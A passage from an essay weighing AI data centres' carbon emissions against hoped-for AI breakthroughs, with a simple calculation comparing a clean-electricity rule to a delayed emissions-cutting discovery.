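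This is a strong objection to using past savings to excuse present emissions. It applies less to future savings, because a search for proven savings can't include discoveries that nobody has made yet. General-purpose models now outperform people on some of the hardest tests, so they could plausibly help design a better battery, but someone would still have to build and pay for it. In the Jacobin article, Noah Gordon points out that removing carbon from the air earns nobody any money, so even a brilliant method might need government funding.

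The weakest part of the argument is the claim that limiting emissions would deprive the world of these discoveries. Suppose that a rule requiring clean electricity delayed an AI breakthrough by one year, and that the breakthrough would cut the world's emissions by a tenth. Data centres produce about 0.5 per cent of energy emissions, so ten years of clean electricity would save 5 per cent of one year's world total, even if the industry didn't grow. The delay would add 10 per cent of a year's total, multiplied by the chance that the breakthrough happens. The rule would therefore reduce emissions unless that chance was above 50 per cent. A longer delay or a larger breakthrough would strengthen the case for Schmidt's bet, while further growth in data centres would strengthen the case for the rule. The rule would also prevent deaths from soot every year, whether or not the breakthrough came.
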